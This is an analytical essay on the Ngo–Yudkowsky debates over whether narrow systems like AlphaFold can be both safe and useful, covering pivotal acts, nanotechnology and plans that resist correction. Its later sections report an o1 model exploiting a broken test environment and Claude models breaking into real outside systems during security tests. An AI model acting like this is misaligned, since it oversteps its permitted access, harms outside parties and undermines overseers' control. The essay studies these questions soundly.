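Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about powerful plans. A person following a plan they don't understand is a weak safeguard, and Ngo's formula doesn't make the plan itself any safer.

None of it carries over to AlphaFold, though, which already works on real proteins and still outputs no plan. The closest equivalent would be a system built around AlphaFold, such as a loop that tries millions of amino-acid sequences and keeps those whose predicted shape comes closest to a target. That system would select for a result, and the target could be harmful. But a person would have chosen it, and neither the loop nor AlphaFold would have a model of people that it could use to deceive them. AlphaFold would be one component of the system, much as the visual cortex is one component of the cat.

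Yudkowsky gave Alexander a test for whether a system pursues a goal. A blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. But if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the kitchen counter, got into the drawer where the apples were and blended them, and did this in several different houses, he would say it probably had some consequentialism in it, because it kept reaching the same end from different starting points. AlphaFold is like the ordinary blender by this standard, because when it receives too few related sequences, its predictions get worse and it does nothing to find more.

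### Does the car analogy fit?

Yudkowsky used a comparison with red and blue cars to make a different point, about abilities that nobody asked for. On 5 September, after Ngo suggested that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little awareness of itself, Yudkowsky replied that a driver of red cars has very nearly the skill to drive blue ones, even if it never does. In the same way, an AI might do science without ever modelling itself or its makers, but still be able to if its thinking happened to turn that way. He concluded that if such modelling is dangerous, building an AI that is so close to being able to do it is a risk.

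Yudkowsky's main evidence that selection for some abilities can produce others was human evolution. Natural selection rewarded people for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting their neighbours, and people with the same genes later built nuclear power plants. Ngo thought the right question was how much extra reward an AI designing molecular machines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that nobody ever gained reproductive fitness from nuclear power plants either. Ngo objected that this was special to humans, who have to learn new goals in every generation because the genome can carry so little information. They agreed that they were repeating familiar arguments and moved on.

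Ngo returned to the human example in his write-up, where he doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking, because their brains are very similar to those of chimps and diverged from them quite recently. He gave more weight to bigger brains, small adaptations that help people learn from one another, and the rich culture they grow up in. AIs learn from human culture from the start, he argued, so they should not get a sudden boost from acquiring it later. When he repeated the point in a later exchange quoted in Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replied that AIs have their own advantages, since people can run more and more of an AI but can't do that with a brain. Both points are reasonable, and they make the human case a poor guide to how quickly an AI trained on a single science would become general.

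On Ngo's question about extra reward, AlphaFold would gain none from modeling human psychology, because such a model would take up capacity without making the predicted atom positions more accurate. Yudkowsky could reply that general abilities arise because subproblems overlap, even when nothing rewards the general ability itself. But the subproblems of predicting protein structure would then have to overlap with those of understanding people, and it is hard to see how the geometry of amino acids does.

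The analogy holds for AlphaFold on a smaller scale, in that the system handled many proteins unlike those it had trained on. But AlphaFold 2 did badly on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other chains, and DeepMind had to redesign and retrain it to do better. Since its skill carried over poorly even to that neighbouring problem, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to persuading people. Driving a red car and driving a blue one involve nearly all the same difficulties. Two other tasks may not, even if both are intellectual, so each pair has to be judged separately.

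Yudkowsky's own principles also imply that AlphaFold should be safe. On 5 September he considered an AI that does science only on observations it did not help produce. He called this "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", though he warned that training might still produce an active scientist if that were a simple solution. AlphaFold fits the description because it learned from structures that other people had worked out.

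Yudkowsky later gave Alexander a list of conditions under which people could possibly get away with training even a general AI. The situations the AI encounters in use must match those in training, its outputs during training must not be able to harm its operators, the training score must capture everything the operators want, and its general intelligence must not exceed a human's. AlphaFold comes close to meeting all of these conditions, but Yudkowsky worried that no known task that could save the world fits them.

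### The theorem that a shallow system might prove

Yudkowsky conceded the most to Ngo on mathematics. He imagined aliens offering a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about the prime factors of whole numbers. In that case, he said, people would have a plausible way to save the world. They could try to build a shallow theorem-prover that learned proof patterns through self-play and made up for its lack of depth with a very deep search. He wasn't sure this would work. The search might need an outer framework like AlphaZero's, which could be powerful without being able to reflect on itself.

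Ngo said he was instead thinking of an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans but perhaps understands nothing else. Yudkowsky was much more doubtful about that. He said human mathematics is full of goals because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. He also thought people do mathematics by reusing the reasoning they apply to handaxes and to each other, so an AI that understood mathematics deeply might well be able to apply its methods to those things too. He was fairly relaxed about a general AI trained only on subjects like mathematics if it was no cleverer than a village idiot, but more worried about one at Einstein's level.

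Yudkowsky's concession covers AlphaFold if AlphaFold is shallow. His test for shallowness was to give a system an example mildly outside its training data and see whether it failed. AlphaFold did well on new proteins with no close relative in its training data, but it often failed when it had few related sequences to work from. These mixed results seem to fit Ngo's continuous scale, from memorised patterns to real understanding, better than Yudkowsky's two classes. If so, a system can acquire some depth in one subject without acquiring goals, which is slightly more than Yudkowsky had conceded.

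### When models trained to reason keep going

Ngo's argument also implies that an AI could reason well without being able to persist at a task for much longer than it was trained to, and later AI systems have put this to the test. On 5 September he imagined an AI trained to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that time but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. GPT-3 similarly lost track of long texts. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then coped with about 4,000. This tenfold increase didn't surprise Ngo. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually.

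In his September write-up, he distinguished between training a model to predict text and other data, rewarding it for success at bounded tasks, and rewarding it for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from the last of these. He thought such a disaster was far off because feedback on long-term results arrives slowly and realistic artificial environments are hard to make.

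In 2025 Soares offered OpenAI's o1 model, which he described as trained largely on mathematics, as a counterexample to the hope that training on intellectual tasks leaves an AI without persistent goals. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that when a fault made one of its security tests impossible to solve as intended, the model exploited a weakness in the testing setup to get the answer anyway. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless in itself but saw some key elements of power-seeking in it, because the model had gained extra resources when its goal turned out to be unreachable.

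This is like the blender going after the apples, but it is weaker evidence about mathematics than Soares's description suggests. OpenAI's document describes a model that was first trained on diverse data and then trained through reinforcement learning to reason step by step. Such data includes a great deal about how computers work and how people get around obstacles. OpenAI had also given the model tools and told it to break into something. A fair test of Soares's point would need a model trained only on mathematics.

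Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four later, more serious incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents.

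These incidents count against part of Ngo's view. Each model had a bounded task and pursued it well past the limits its makers intended. None of them displayed agency in Ngo's sense, though, because the testers supplied the goals and there was no sign of large-scale motivations behind them. Ngo himself had become wary of the idea that a highly competent system might care only about the short term. He told Filan that some pressure must have pushed such a system "towards it achieving things on long timeframes". That remark fits the incidents better than his 2021 hope that long-term persistence would be a separate skill, absent unless someone trained for it.

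These incidents don't change AlphaFold's record. Its makers never gave it tools or rewarded it for finishing a task by any route it could find, and it has no other route to look for. But the incidents do make it risky to draw conclusions about a general model from AlphaFold just because both do intellectual work. OpenAI's model had learned to reason through problems, and it used that skill on a broken test too.

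## Could systems like AlphaFold do the tasks that decide the risk?

In 2021, Yudkowsky and Soares thought systems like AlphaFold could not do these tasks, because they expected that saving the world from dangerous AI would take a kind of planning that AlphaFold doesn't do at all. Ngo was much less sure, and Christiano later denied that any single task has to decide the risk.

### Safe enough and strong enough

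Near the start of the first conversation in their transcript, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what sort of AI he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered with a scenario. In the best case, he said, only a few groups will have general AI for between three months and two years. After that, too many people will have code that destroys the world if anyone turns it up far enough. One of the early groups therefore has to use its own AI to stop everyone else from building the dangerous kind, which Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act. He knew of no way for people to do this without AI, since if there were one, he said, they could do it right away.

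On this view, calling an AI harmless means little until somebody says what the AI is for. If a rock could save the world, he told Ngo, "I can build you a very safe rock." He also offered a one-line program that prints a message telling Ngo to save the world. The program is perfectly safe, but it leaves all the hard thinking to Ngo.

Yudkowsky accepted that this test could support Ngo's view. He said that a pivotal act that needed only supreme pattern recognition would instantly become the main direction of research, but he couldn't think of one.

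His standard example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating molecular machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the type of chip that most AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this. Machines that work in the open world have to handle many details, so the act would be far from the easiest to carry out safely. He had an easier one in mind but wouldn't name it, because it was also far from politically acceptable. He used the GPU example to show roughly how much power an act would need and how much outrage it would cause.

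Nanotechnology also seemed less dangerous to Yudkowsky than Ngo's suggestion of having AI make progress on alignment faster than people can. He replied that an AI doing alignment research would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that designs molecular machines might not need to do either.

Two months later, Yudkowsky gave Shah another reason for using nanotechnology as an example. According to the log by Shah and Yudkowsky, he thought optimists described future AI so abstractly that its abilities could change with the question. They imagine "an AI that helps humans" handing over complete recipes for protein factories when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. In his view, the nanotechnology example prevents this shift. If an AI sends megabytes of instructions to tiny manipulators that lay trillions of atoms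 in place, it is plain both that the AI is powerful and that no human could check what all the instructions were for.

Yudkowsky's demand that optimists give one example that is both useful enough and safe enough is reasonable, but he also chose how difficult the task must be. If the standard is a technology that nobody has managed to build, no existing system will meet it. AlphaFold's relevance therefore depends on how close it comes to that standard, and on whether the standard is the right one.

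### From folding a protein to designing a computer

On 8 September 2021, Ngo asked for the most relevant differences between solving protein folding and designing nanotechnology that, for instance, assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought much of his view might depend on the answer. He considered the task of making protein factories that build nanofactories, which in turn build machines meeting some demanding engineering goal. If this posed no mental challenges "different in kind from protein folding", he said, people could maybe just do it with AlphaFold 3, which did not yet exist but would be as safe as AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe the condition held, and he thought that anyone with a specific explanation of why the world still lacks a nanoengineer capable of this would see that the job takes different kinds of thinking.

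Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaFold 2 was safe, and that a successor doing the same kind of work would be too, however valuable its results. The whole argument then depends on the phrase "different in kind", and he didn't explain the differences that evening.

In a later conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what steps inventing nanotechnology would take. Yudkowsky said it would partly require inventing new concepts. Ngo concluded that something like AlphaFold would do only a very small proportion of the work, and Yudkowsky agreed, adding that this was why DeepMind had not taken over the world the year before. Yudkowsky also said that real tests are expensive, full simulation would take an impossible amount of computation, and there are too few examples to train on. These obstacles are easier to assess than a general claim about depth, and predicting protein structures does differ from inventing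 nanotechnology on each of them.

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank and from evolutionarily related protein sequences. No comparable archive exists for self-assembling computers. Living cells are a partial substitute because they contain many molecular machines that a designer working with proteins can learn from. These examples become less helpful as a design departs further from biology.

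Ngo suggested that people might train a second narrow system to supply the missing simulations. Yudkowsky replied that if a civilisation has too few samples to train its AI on the problem, it also has too few to train an AI that generates more samples. AlphaFold 2 is a partial counterexample, because it improved by training on its own confident predictions. But DeepMind could do this only because the first network had already learned to predict well from real structures. Nobody has a comparable starting point for the self-assembling computer, so Yudkowsky's reply seems right about the finished machine, though perhaps not about every part of it.

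The answers are also harder to score. One automatic measure works for every protein structure. But somebody has to build a design to find out whether it assembles itself into a computer, and if it fails, they may not be able to tell which of its many parts was wrong. The problem is worse if people can't read the instructions, as Yudkowsky worries, because a machine could pass the test and also do something its builders didn't ask for.

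A nanofactory would also need vast numbers of parts to work together without interfering with each other, and AlphaFold 2 already had trouble when several chains shaped one another. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a sceptical essay by a pseudonymous computational physicist, describes a simulated tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was stable on its own, but when two of them met, they could fuse and become useless, or one could pull hydrogen atoms off the other and ruin itself. Even a perfect prediction of a single tool's structure would not have revealed these reactions.

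The need for experiments is probably the most important difference. Biologists had already done the experiments AlphaFold relied on, but nobody has done the equivalent work for molecular manufacturing. That work would require deciding what to test, learning from failures and deciding again, which is much closer to planning than anything AlphaFold does.

So a larger AlphaFold could not simply move on to nanotechnology, but that doesn't mean any system that could do this work must be dangerous. Yudkowsky argued for that separately. He thought an AI able to discard its old assumptions, work out which questions to ask and plan how to answer them in a domain it had never trained on would also notice that the world contains humans, and notice itself. Scarce data and slow experiments are weaker support for the claim that such a system must be dangerous, because they would hold back a dangerous planner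 too, and human scientists could choose and run many of the experiments themselves.

Ngo had raised a similar objection in September. Yudkowsky had asked whether an AI might design nanosystems the way a beaver builds dams, using a bundle of specialised abilities and no general one. He doubted it, because there are so many useful things that no animal does, such as smelting iron to make better claws. Ngo answered that some things humans find trivial, such as spinning wheels, can be very hard for evolution, and that animals might have developed quite differently with a little human help. He suggested that people could likewise fill in the gaps for less general AIs. This is a good point about AlphaFold, which depends on people to supply its inputs and use its outputs.

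Even so, thinking through the steps in the later conversation made Ngo more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view that general intelligence will bring a sudden jump in what AI can do. It also made him expect general intelligence to take longer, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow AI.

### The narrow nanoengineer as a miracle

Yudkowsky allowed that he might be wrong about this. Before answering Ngo's question directly, he described an AI whose "zillions of shallow patterns" together let it do nanoengineering. It would understand the goal and plan well enough to design the machines, but would never learn generally enough to understand the wider world, including humans. He called this "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get."

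Yudkowsky meant the remark less hopefully than it may sound. He immediately added that his model doesn't predict this outcome, and that people whose model predicts their death shouldn't start believing in particular miracles but should stay open to any miracle, including ones nobody has thought of. Shah later cited the remark to explain why he had described Yudkowsky as finding a related idea plausible, that narrow AI might do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky had objected that this was "just not plausible", because such research is lethally powerful work however an AI does it. Shah concluded that an outcome can be likelier than other miracles and still be a miracle.

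AlphaFold went further than most people expected of a specialised system, which should make it look somewhat more likely that trillions of thoughts too shallow to notice humans could be enough for nanotechnology. But Yudkowsky also pointed out that the tasks AI manages surprisingly early will tend to be those that turn out to need surprisingly little depth, and he would still have been astonished if nanotechnology were one of them. He also thought that if people did train a system until it produced good hypotheses about nanotechnology, they had probably trained it past the point where shallowness kept it safe.

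### The AlphaFold 3 that DeepMind built

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It can predict some molecular interactions that AlphaFold 2 couldn't, but it doesn't design anything. A person with a design can use it to check whether the molecules are likely to fit together, but still has to make and test them.

Other programs do design proteins. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and Jumper for his work on computational protein design. The same year, DeepMind announced AlphaProteo, which proposes new proteins that bind to a target the user chooses. Like a search loop built around AlphaFold, these programs look for a molecule that produces a chosen result, without any model of people. They are therefore evidence against the idea that design, unlike prediction, requires a dangerous planner.

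AlphaFold 3 and AlphaProteo don't meet Yudkowsky's condition, though. A protein that binds to a target has one function, which a person has defined in advance. They can't work out what parts a self-assembling computer would need, what each part should do, or which experiment to run when the first version fails. If a team built one with their help, the people on the team would have to work those things out.

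### Soares on plans like lasers

In notes written on 12 September, Soares argued that a task that decides the fate of the world would demand more than shallow patterns. He first considered the plan itself, apart from whatever wrote it. If a short list of simple actions could save the world, he reasoned, somebody could start on it today. A plan that works must therefore involve a long series of clever actions that force history into a narrow range of outcomes.

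Soares asked readers to imagine a plan for founding a Silicon Valley company that succeeds virtually every time anyone carries it out. The plan would have to explain how to identify and respond to competitors, perhaps with superhumanly good methods for understanding their psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. It would succeed in so many different circumstances because it kept correcting its course. Soares was frightened that this ability does not determine where the course leads. The plan would be just as frightening if nothing resembling an agent had written it.

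The image of a laser came from Yudkowsky, who had compared good reasoning to light in which all the photons point the same way. Soares contrasted a laser-like plan, whose steps add up, with a plan whose steps undo each other's work. For example, one step might trade five oranges for two apples and the next trade the two apples for four oranges, which loses an orange for nothing. Soares thought that if you forced a large language model of the time to write a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would be full of impossible actions and steps that worked against each other.

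Soares then used the laser to explain why control is difficult. A plan that reaches a distant target has to refocus in fog and redirect itself when it meets mirrors. In his analogy, people who shut the AI down are like fog, and people who try to change its aim are like mirrors. These people want a plan that overcomes every disturbance except their own, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object. Yudkowsky approved of the analogy.

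AlphaFold has no such plan to correct. Soares expected this to limit its importance as much as its danger. He predicted that AIs built from memorised shallow patterns would neither save nor destroy the world, and that the serious problems would begin after a "phase shift", when AIs could make deep, laser-like plans. He said he put roughly none of his effort into aligning the shallow kind. He also admitted that shallow systems, GPT in particular, had already surprised him and might do so again.

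The argument is strong where a single plan has to succeed against many obstacles. Soares anticipated the obvious reply that people and an AI could revise the plan together as they go. He said that such a loop is still a plan in his sense, insofar as it works. He is right that something in the loop must keep the project on course. But if the AI is like AlphaFold, the people do that, and they can stop or change their minds in the ordinary way. His argument then becomes a claim that people with narrow tools can't steer well enough. He may be right about that too, but the laser analogy doesn't show it.

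### Must one act be pivotal?

Ngo doubted the pivotal-act framing from the first day. Yudkowsky had complained that he could spend the rest of his life debating people who were optimistic only because they didn't know enough to rule things out. He wanted Ngo to say what he knew that made alignment look achievable. Ngo called this a fair point, but said that the framing "builds in doom by default". He didn't develop the objection, and agreed to work within the framing for the time being. Presumably he meant that anyone who accepts the framing has to assume the world will end unless somebody can name the act that saves it, so being uncertain counts as losing the argument.

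The acts Ngo did name were political. AI might help monitor every advanced project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might produce arguments and demonstrations that scared the world's key decision-makers into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that countries don't behave as the monitoring plan requires, and that monitoring at a politically realistic level would fail once the know-how spread. He also asked why countries couldn't do this now, since the AI would be doing little of the work. He said that arguments compelling enough to scare decision-makers into slowing down would amount to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst ability one could try to align.

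The "why not now" reply depends on what is politically impossible today staying impossible. Ngo expected the first powerful AIs to create great wealth and useful science, after which people would take the danger much more seriously. He later gave an example of an option that appeared with time: controlling computing power hardly looked like a way to influence AI before modern machine learning, but it looked promising by 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that governments might have some control over a narrow supply chain for AI chips.

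Ngo and Yudkowsky also argued about nuclear weapons. Ngo suggested that a 1930s Yudkowsky would have called the actual history of the next 80 years insanely optimistic. Yudkowsky said he might have, and agreed that things had gone surprisingly well. But he thought AI would be harder to manage, because nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war, whereas AI would produce more and more wealth as people made it more powerful, until it passed some unmarked point and killed everyone. That difference is serious, but the nuclear case still shows that the world can stay within a fairly narrow range of outcomes for decades without anyone carrying out a single, tightly focused plan.

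Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) makes the most direct attack on the idea of a pivotal act. It responds to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which says that none of the difficulties of alignment would be impossible for human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky argued that people won't have the time or the retries, so he wanted an act that would give them more time. According to a reader's *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, he also doesn't believe that an AI weak enough to be safe could perform even a weak pivotal act.

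Christiano agreed with much of the pessimism. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in something like an abrupt coup. But he called the idea of a pivotal act misguided, because aligned AI can reduce the danger in several ways at once, none of which has to be decisive. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be, and use up the "free energy" (roughly, the easy opportunities nobody has taken yet) that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively.

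Christiano also found the pivotal acts unrealistic. He argued that a laboratory powerful enough to take away everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought traditional policy work was unlikely to succeed by historical standards, but much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival would suggest.

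Nanotechnology is much less central to the risk in Christiano's account. He again expected weaker AIs to have large effects first, this time because training keeps selecting for AIs that do impressive things. He thought that before any AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, others would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. He expected early transformative AIs to learn smaller tasks with quicker feedback, then combine these abilities on big technological projects in large collaborations, with many humans at first and fewer over time. He also thought Yudkowsky was too sure that people couldn't check an AI's contributions, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development.

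The best case for AlphaFold's relevance is that several narrow models could share a job. A project to design molecular machines could use one model to predict how parts fit, another to propose parts and a third to suggest the next experiment. But Christiano most wanted help with alignment research, which requires systems that generate ideas, find problems with them and suggest changes. Those systems are general, and much more like a colleague than like AlphaFold. The collaborations he describes also become more automated over time, and at some point the machines would be doing the steering that worries Soares. The claim that verification is easier applies well to AlphaFold, since an experiment can show that a predicted structure is wrong, but less well to a huge design with a hidden second function.

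Yudkowsky had already given Ngo a reason to doubt that small contributions would add up. He expected companies to use narrow AI in products where humans do most of the work and the AI does one thing, then take the profits and stop there. This is a guess about business and regulation more than about intelligence, so AlphaFold's performance could not settle it.

Shah took a position between the two. He thought that measures such as having an AI state plans without carrying them out raise the level of intelligence at which things go fatally wrong, possibly far enough for people to perform a pivotal act first. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* still calls for powerful aligned AI, but not for a single pivotal act. It proposes the term "AI defense system", which leaves open the form of the defence. AlphaFold could plausibly be part of such a system, for instance in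 vaccine work, but it couldn't be the whole system.

### Is nanotechnology a fair measure?

Some critics doubt that the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky describes can be achieved soon, or at all. titotal's essay examines the best-known proposal, building with diamond and similarly stiff materials by mechanically pushing atoms into place. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who took up the idea in the early 2000s, describes the goal as a factory, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that would turn simple feedstock such as natural gas into atomically precise products.

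The group planned to have programmable assembly working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. According to titotal, everything on its list of publications is theoretical or computational. One of its papers simulated the carbon-placing tool described earlier. With silicon at the tip, the tool failed to leave its two carbon atoms on the surface every time, and with germanium it failed four times out of five. (A later simulation found that the germanium version always worked, which titotal thought odd.)

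Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images of its surface. They then moved to silicon and eventually made a mechanical switch a few atoms in size. He said nobody had yet used such instruments to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Early enthusiasts had been far more hopeful, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

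*Grey goo is unlikely* raises physical objections to several designs for self-replicating machines that are supposed to outdo living cells. Ordinary 3D printers melt their material, for example, but large temperature differences can't last at such small scales. A machine made largely of a rare element would also struggle to find enough of it to copy itself, just as a shortage of iron often limits algae growth.

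titotal's account of AI in the laboratory is out of date, since it was written in 2023, when the author used AI mainly to speed up coding and help with bureaucratic applications. The argument about bottlenecks holds up better. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but someone still has to order equipment, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. Theory can't replace the experiments, because the underlying equations are too hard to solve exactly and accurate quantum simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers.

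Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that this missed the main point. He granted that human science might well take many decades, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He guessed there was about a 50% chance of some extremely powerful nanofactory-like technology, and only about a 5% chance that it would be made of diamond-like material. He thought that people could do physical work for the AIs, and that a specialised automated laboratory might take less than a year to build, or a couple of years at most. titotal expected either route to be too slow, and doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate. Both thought it at least about 95% likely that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is physically possible. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50% figure, and thought titotal had done the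 same.

The failures with diamond are good evidence against that material and against confident timetables. They are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with whatever material it chose, and titotal said the essay was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole. The failures support what Yudkowsky told Ngo about expensive tests and inadequate simulations, but they are also a problem for him, because the same obstacles would slow down an AI that was trying to kill people with nanotechnology.

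If nanotechnology turns out to be out of reach, Yudkowsky loses his illustration of a pivotal act but could keep the requirement behind it, since he used melting GPUs only to indicate a level of power. He would need another example, and the level of power required might change with it. An act that depended on defending computer networks or verifying a treaty would require different abilities, and narrow tools might cover more or fewer of them. Soares ended the later conversation by separating two disagreements. The first was whether AI will acquire a deep generality that quickly makes it frightening. The second was how easily people could end the period of danger with politics or with AI that isn't frightening. He suspected that Ngo needed to work on the second before he could say which plans he favoured. Ngo replied that coming up with concrete governance plans was in some sense his full-time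 job, and that he still felt quite a way behind.

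## What does AlphaFold reveal about open-ended scientific research?

AlphaFold alone reveals rather little about open-ended research, because biologists had already decided what to ask and what an answer would look like. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on this in a conversation that MIRI published in February 2022. They were less sure how far people could get by combining such systems, and they disagreed about what kind of thinking the rest of research requires. AI has since proved famous conjectures and run physical experiments, so some of their expectations can now be tested.

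### Concepts that nobody has yet

Ngo asked what people would know once they had invented nanotechnology. He compared it to cars, which have thousands of parts that each do a specific job, and he thought the deep principles behind engines had not been crucial to building early engines. Yudkowsky replied that this was historically false, because steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat and its flow. He expected nanotechnology to need equations or other abstract concepts that don't exist yet.

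This was why Ngo concluded that AlphaFold, which can't generate such concepts, would contribute so little. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it lacks both "the machinery to invent those concepts" and the machinery to use them.

AlphaFold may well have learned regularities about proteins that no biologist has named, but it can only use them to place atoms. A physicist who learns what energy is, by contrast, can apply the idea to engines, stars and muscles. If a biologist came up with a new idea about how proteins move, someone would have to build a different system to incorporate it.

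Yudkowsky's history is less reliable. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Engineers evidently made a lot of progress by tinkering. That supports Ngo's picture of the car, but tinkering needs cheap trials, and Yudkowsky expected trials in nanotechnology to be expensive.

Ngo found the argument about AlphaFold fairly persuasive, but he still expected people to find "increasingly clever ways to leverage narrow systems". Yudkowsky, however, had replied that another AI could not make up for missing training samples.

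People have found clever new uses for AlphaFold, much as Ngo expected. *In silico discovery of nanobody binders to a G-protein coupled receptor* describes one for AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of the system for proteins made of several chains. The researchers wanted nanobodies, which are small antibodies, that stick to a receptor involved in itching. They took published structures of nanobodies attached to similar receptors and worked out which of the program's outputs separated real pairs from false ones. Using those outputs to screen new candidates, they found nanobodies that bound the receptor strongly and affected its signalling in cells. They could turn a structure predictor into a screening test without a large new collection of examples because the program already encoded a lot about how proteins fit together. But people came up with the idea, and it was an idea about proteins. The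 case supports Ngo's view of how much can come from recombining narrow tools, but neither strengthens nor weakens Yudkowsky's claim about concepts.

### What research adds to proving theorems

In September 2021, according to the first Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he considered scientific problems much thornier than theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky said that was one factor, and added that a scientist has to make up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI doing science has to model it. He said that on many interpretations of doing science, the AI also has to think up experiments.

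He described choosing experiments as a kind of planning. The AI has to search for a setup whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. Statisticians measure how well a setup does this by its expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about the right theory before the experiment minus the average uncertainty afterwards. If two theories are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. An experiment gains the whole bit if the theories predict opposite results with certainty, and nothing if they predict the same result.

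AlphaFold does a small part of open-ended scientific research. Each structure it predicts is a hypothesis that people can test by measuring the protein. But all its hypotheses have the same form, and it never proposes a measurement.

Ngo didn't think these additions marked a sharp boundary. He said that modelling the world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations, which barely differ from mathematics, to people running around in bodies. He said causal impact is also a matter of degree, and good science needs far less of it than running a company does. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of impact matters less than the facilities a mind needs to have any impact at all. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million.

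The vaccine example suits a facility that is general from the start, but Yudkowsky also described something in between, an AI that reasons about causal impacts in "only this one preprogrammed domain", using a part separate from the rest of its thinking. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) presents something like this. Its system, Auto-PSYCH, does research in cognitive psychology, where theories can be written as computer programs and experiments usually run online. AI agents develop the theories, and the system chooses what to show its human subjects by expected information gain across the theories collected so far. That choice is consequentialist, but it is based on only one consequence, the change in the odds between theories. The agents that write the theories have no such narrow limits built in.

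### Effort and insight

Late in the second conversation, Ngo described two ways scientific discovery might work. It might take active effort, with scientists choosing and testing hypotheses in a very goal-directed way. Or it might depend on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with the insights' effects on the world. If discovery depends mainly on insight, an AI could provide that insight without having any goals, much as AlphaFold predicts protein structures.

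Yudkowsky said flatly that the effort model is true and the insight model is false. He thought insight looks disconnected from goals only to people who can't see what produces it. In his view, flashes of insight come to people who were looking in nonrandom places. Even if they looked on pure intuition, past success and failure had trained that intuition, much as adults can walk without planning each step because they learned from falling over as babies.

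Ngo thought the effort model probably fits human scientists better, but perhaps only because evolution optimised people so little for science. For something evolution optimised people for heavily, such as physical activity, he suggested the analogy of a coach and a player. The coach says what to practise, but the player does almost all the work by practising until their intuitions improve.

AlphaFold fits this analogy fairly well. DeepMind's researchers chose the network's training data and how to score its predictions, and training produced its predictive ability. Yudkowsky's remark about intuition also applies, since success and failure shaped the network, although success meant only matching a known protein structure. Open-ended research is harder to score in this harmless way. If a system is rewarded when an experiment works or a line of inquiry succeeds, it will develop intuitions about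 how to make those things happen.

### Mathematics has fallen

Ngo also made what he called an advance prediction that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly". He expected math to need new techniques, but thought they would be less of a departure from the Go techniques than those had been from the chess techniques. Yudkowsky shared the sense that math is shallower than science, but thought it might not be as shallow as Go, since "Go has fallen and Math has not".

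That remark is now out of date. By late 2026 AI systems, often general-purpose models, had proved major open conjectures, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions that govern how the prime numbers are distributed. A computer has verified the proof, but nobody yet understands it. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, that mathematicians have organised a project called GRH Polymath to extract a version that people can read.

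Yudkowsky said he would be astonished if keeping up with the far reaches of human mathematics turned out to be harder than developing nanotechnology. AI has reached the mathematics first, so this ordering has held up better than his remark about Go.

It is still unclear whether the thinking was shallow. A long proof that nobody understands could consist of an enormous number of small, familiar steps, found by a search too wide for any person. It could also rest on ideas mathematicians don't have yet. A proof checker would accept either. If the GRH Polymath mathematicians can compress the proof into a few new ideas that are useful elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the thinking was deep and that it involved inventing concepts, which AlphaFold doesn't do. If the proof stays complicated however they rearrange it, Ngo's prediction will look more plausible.

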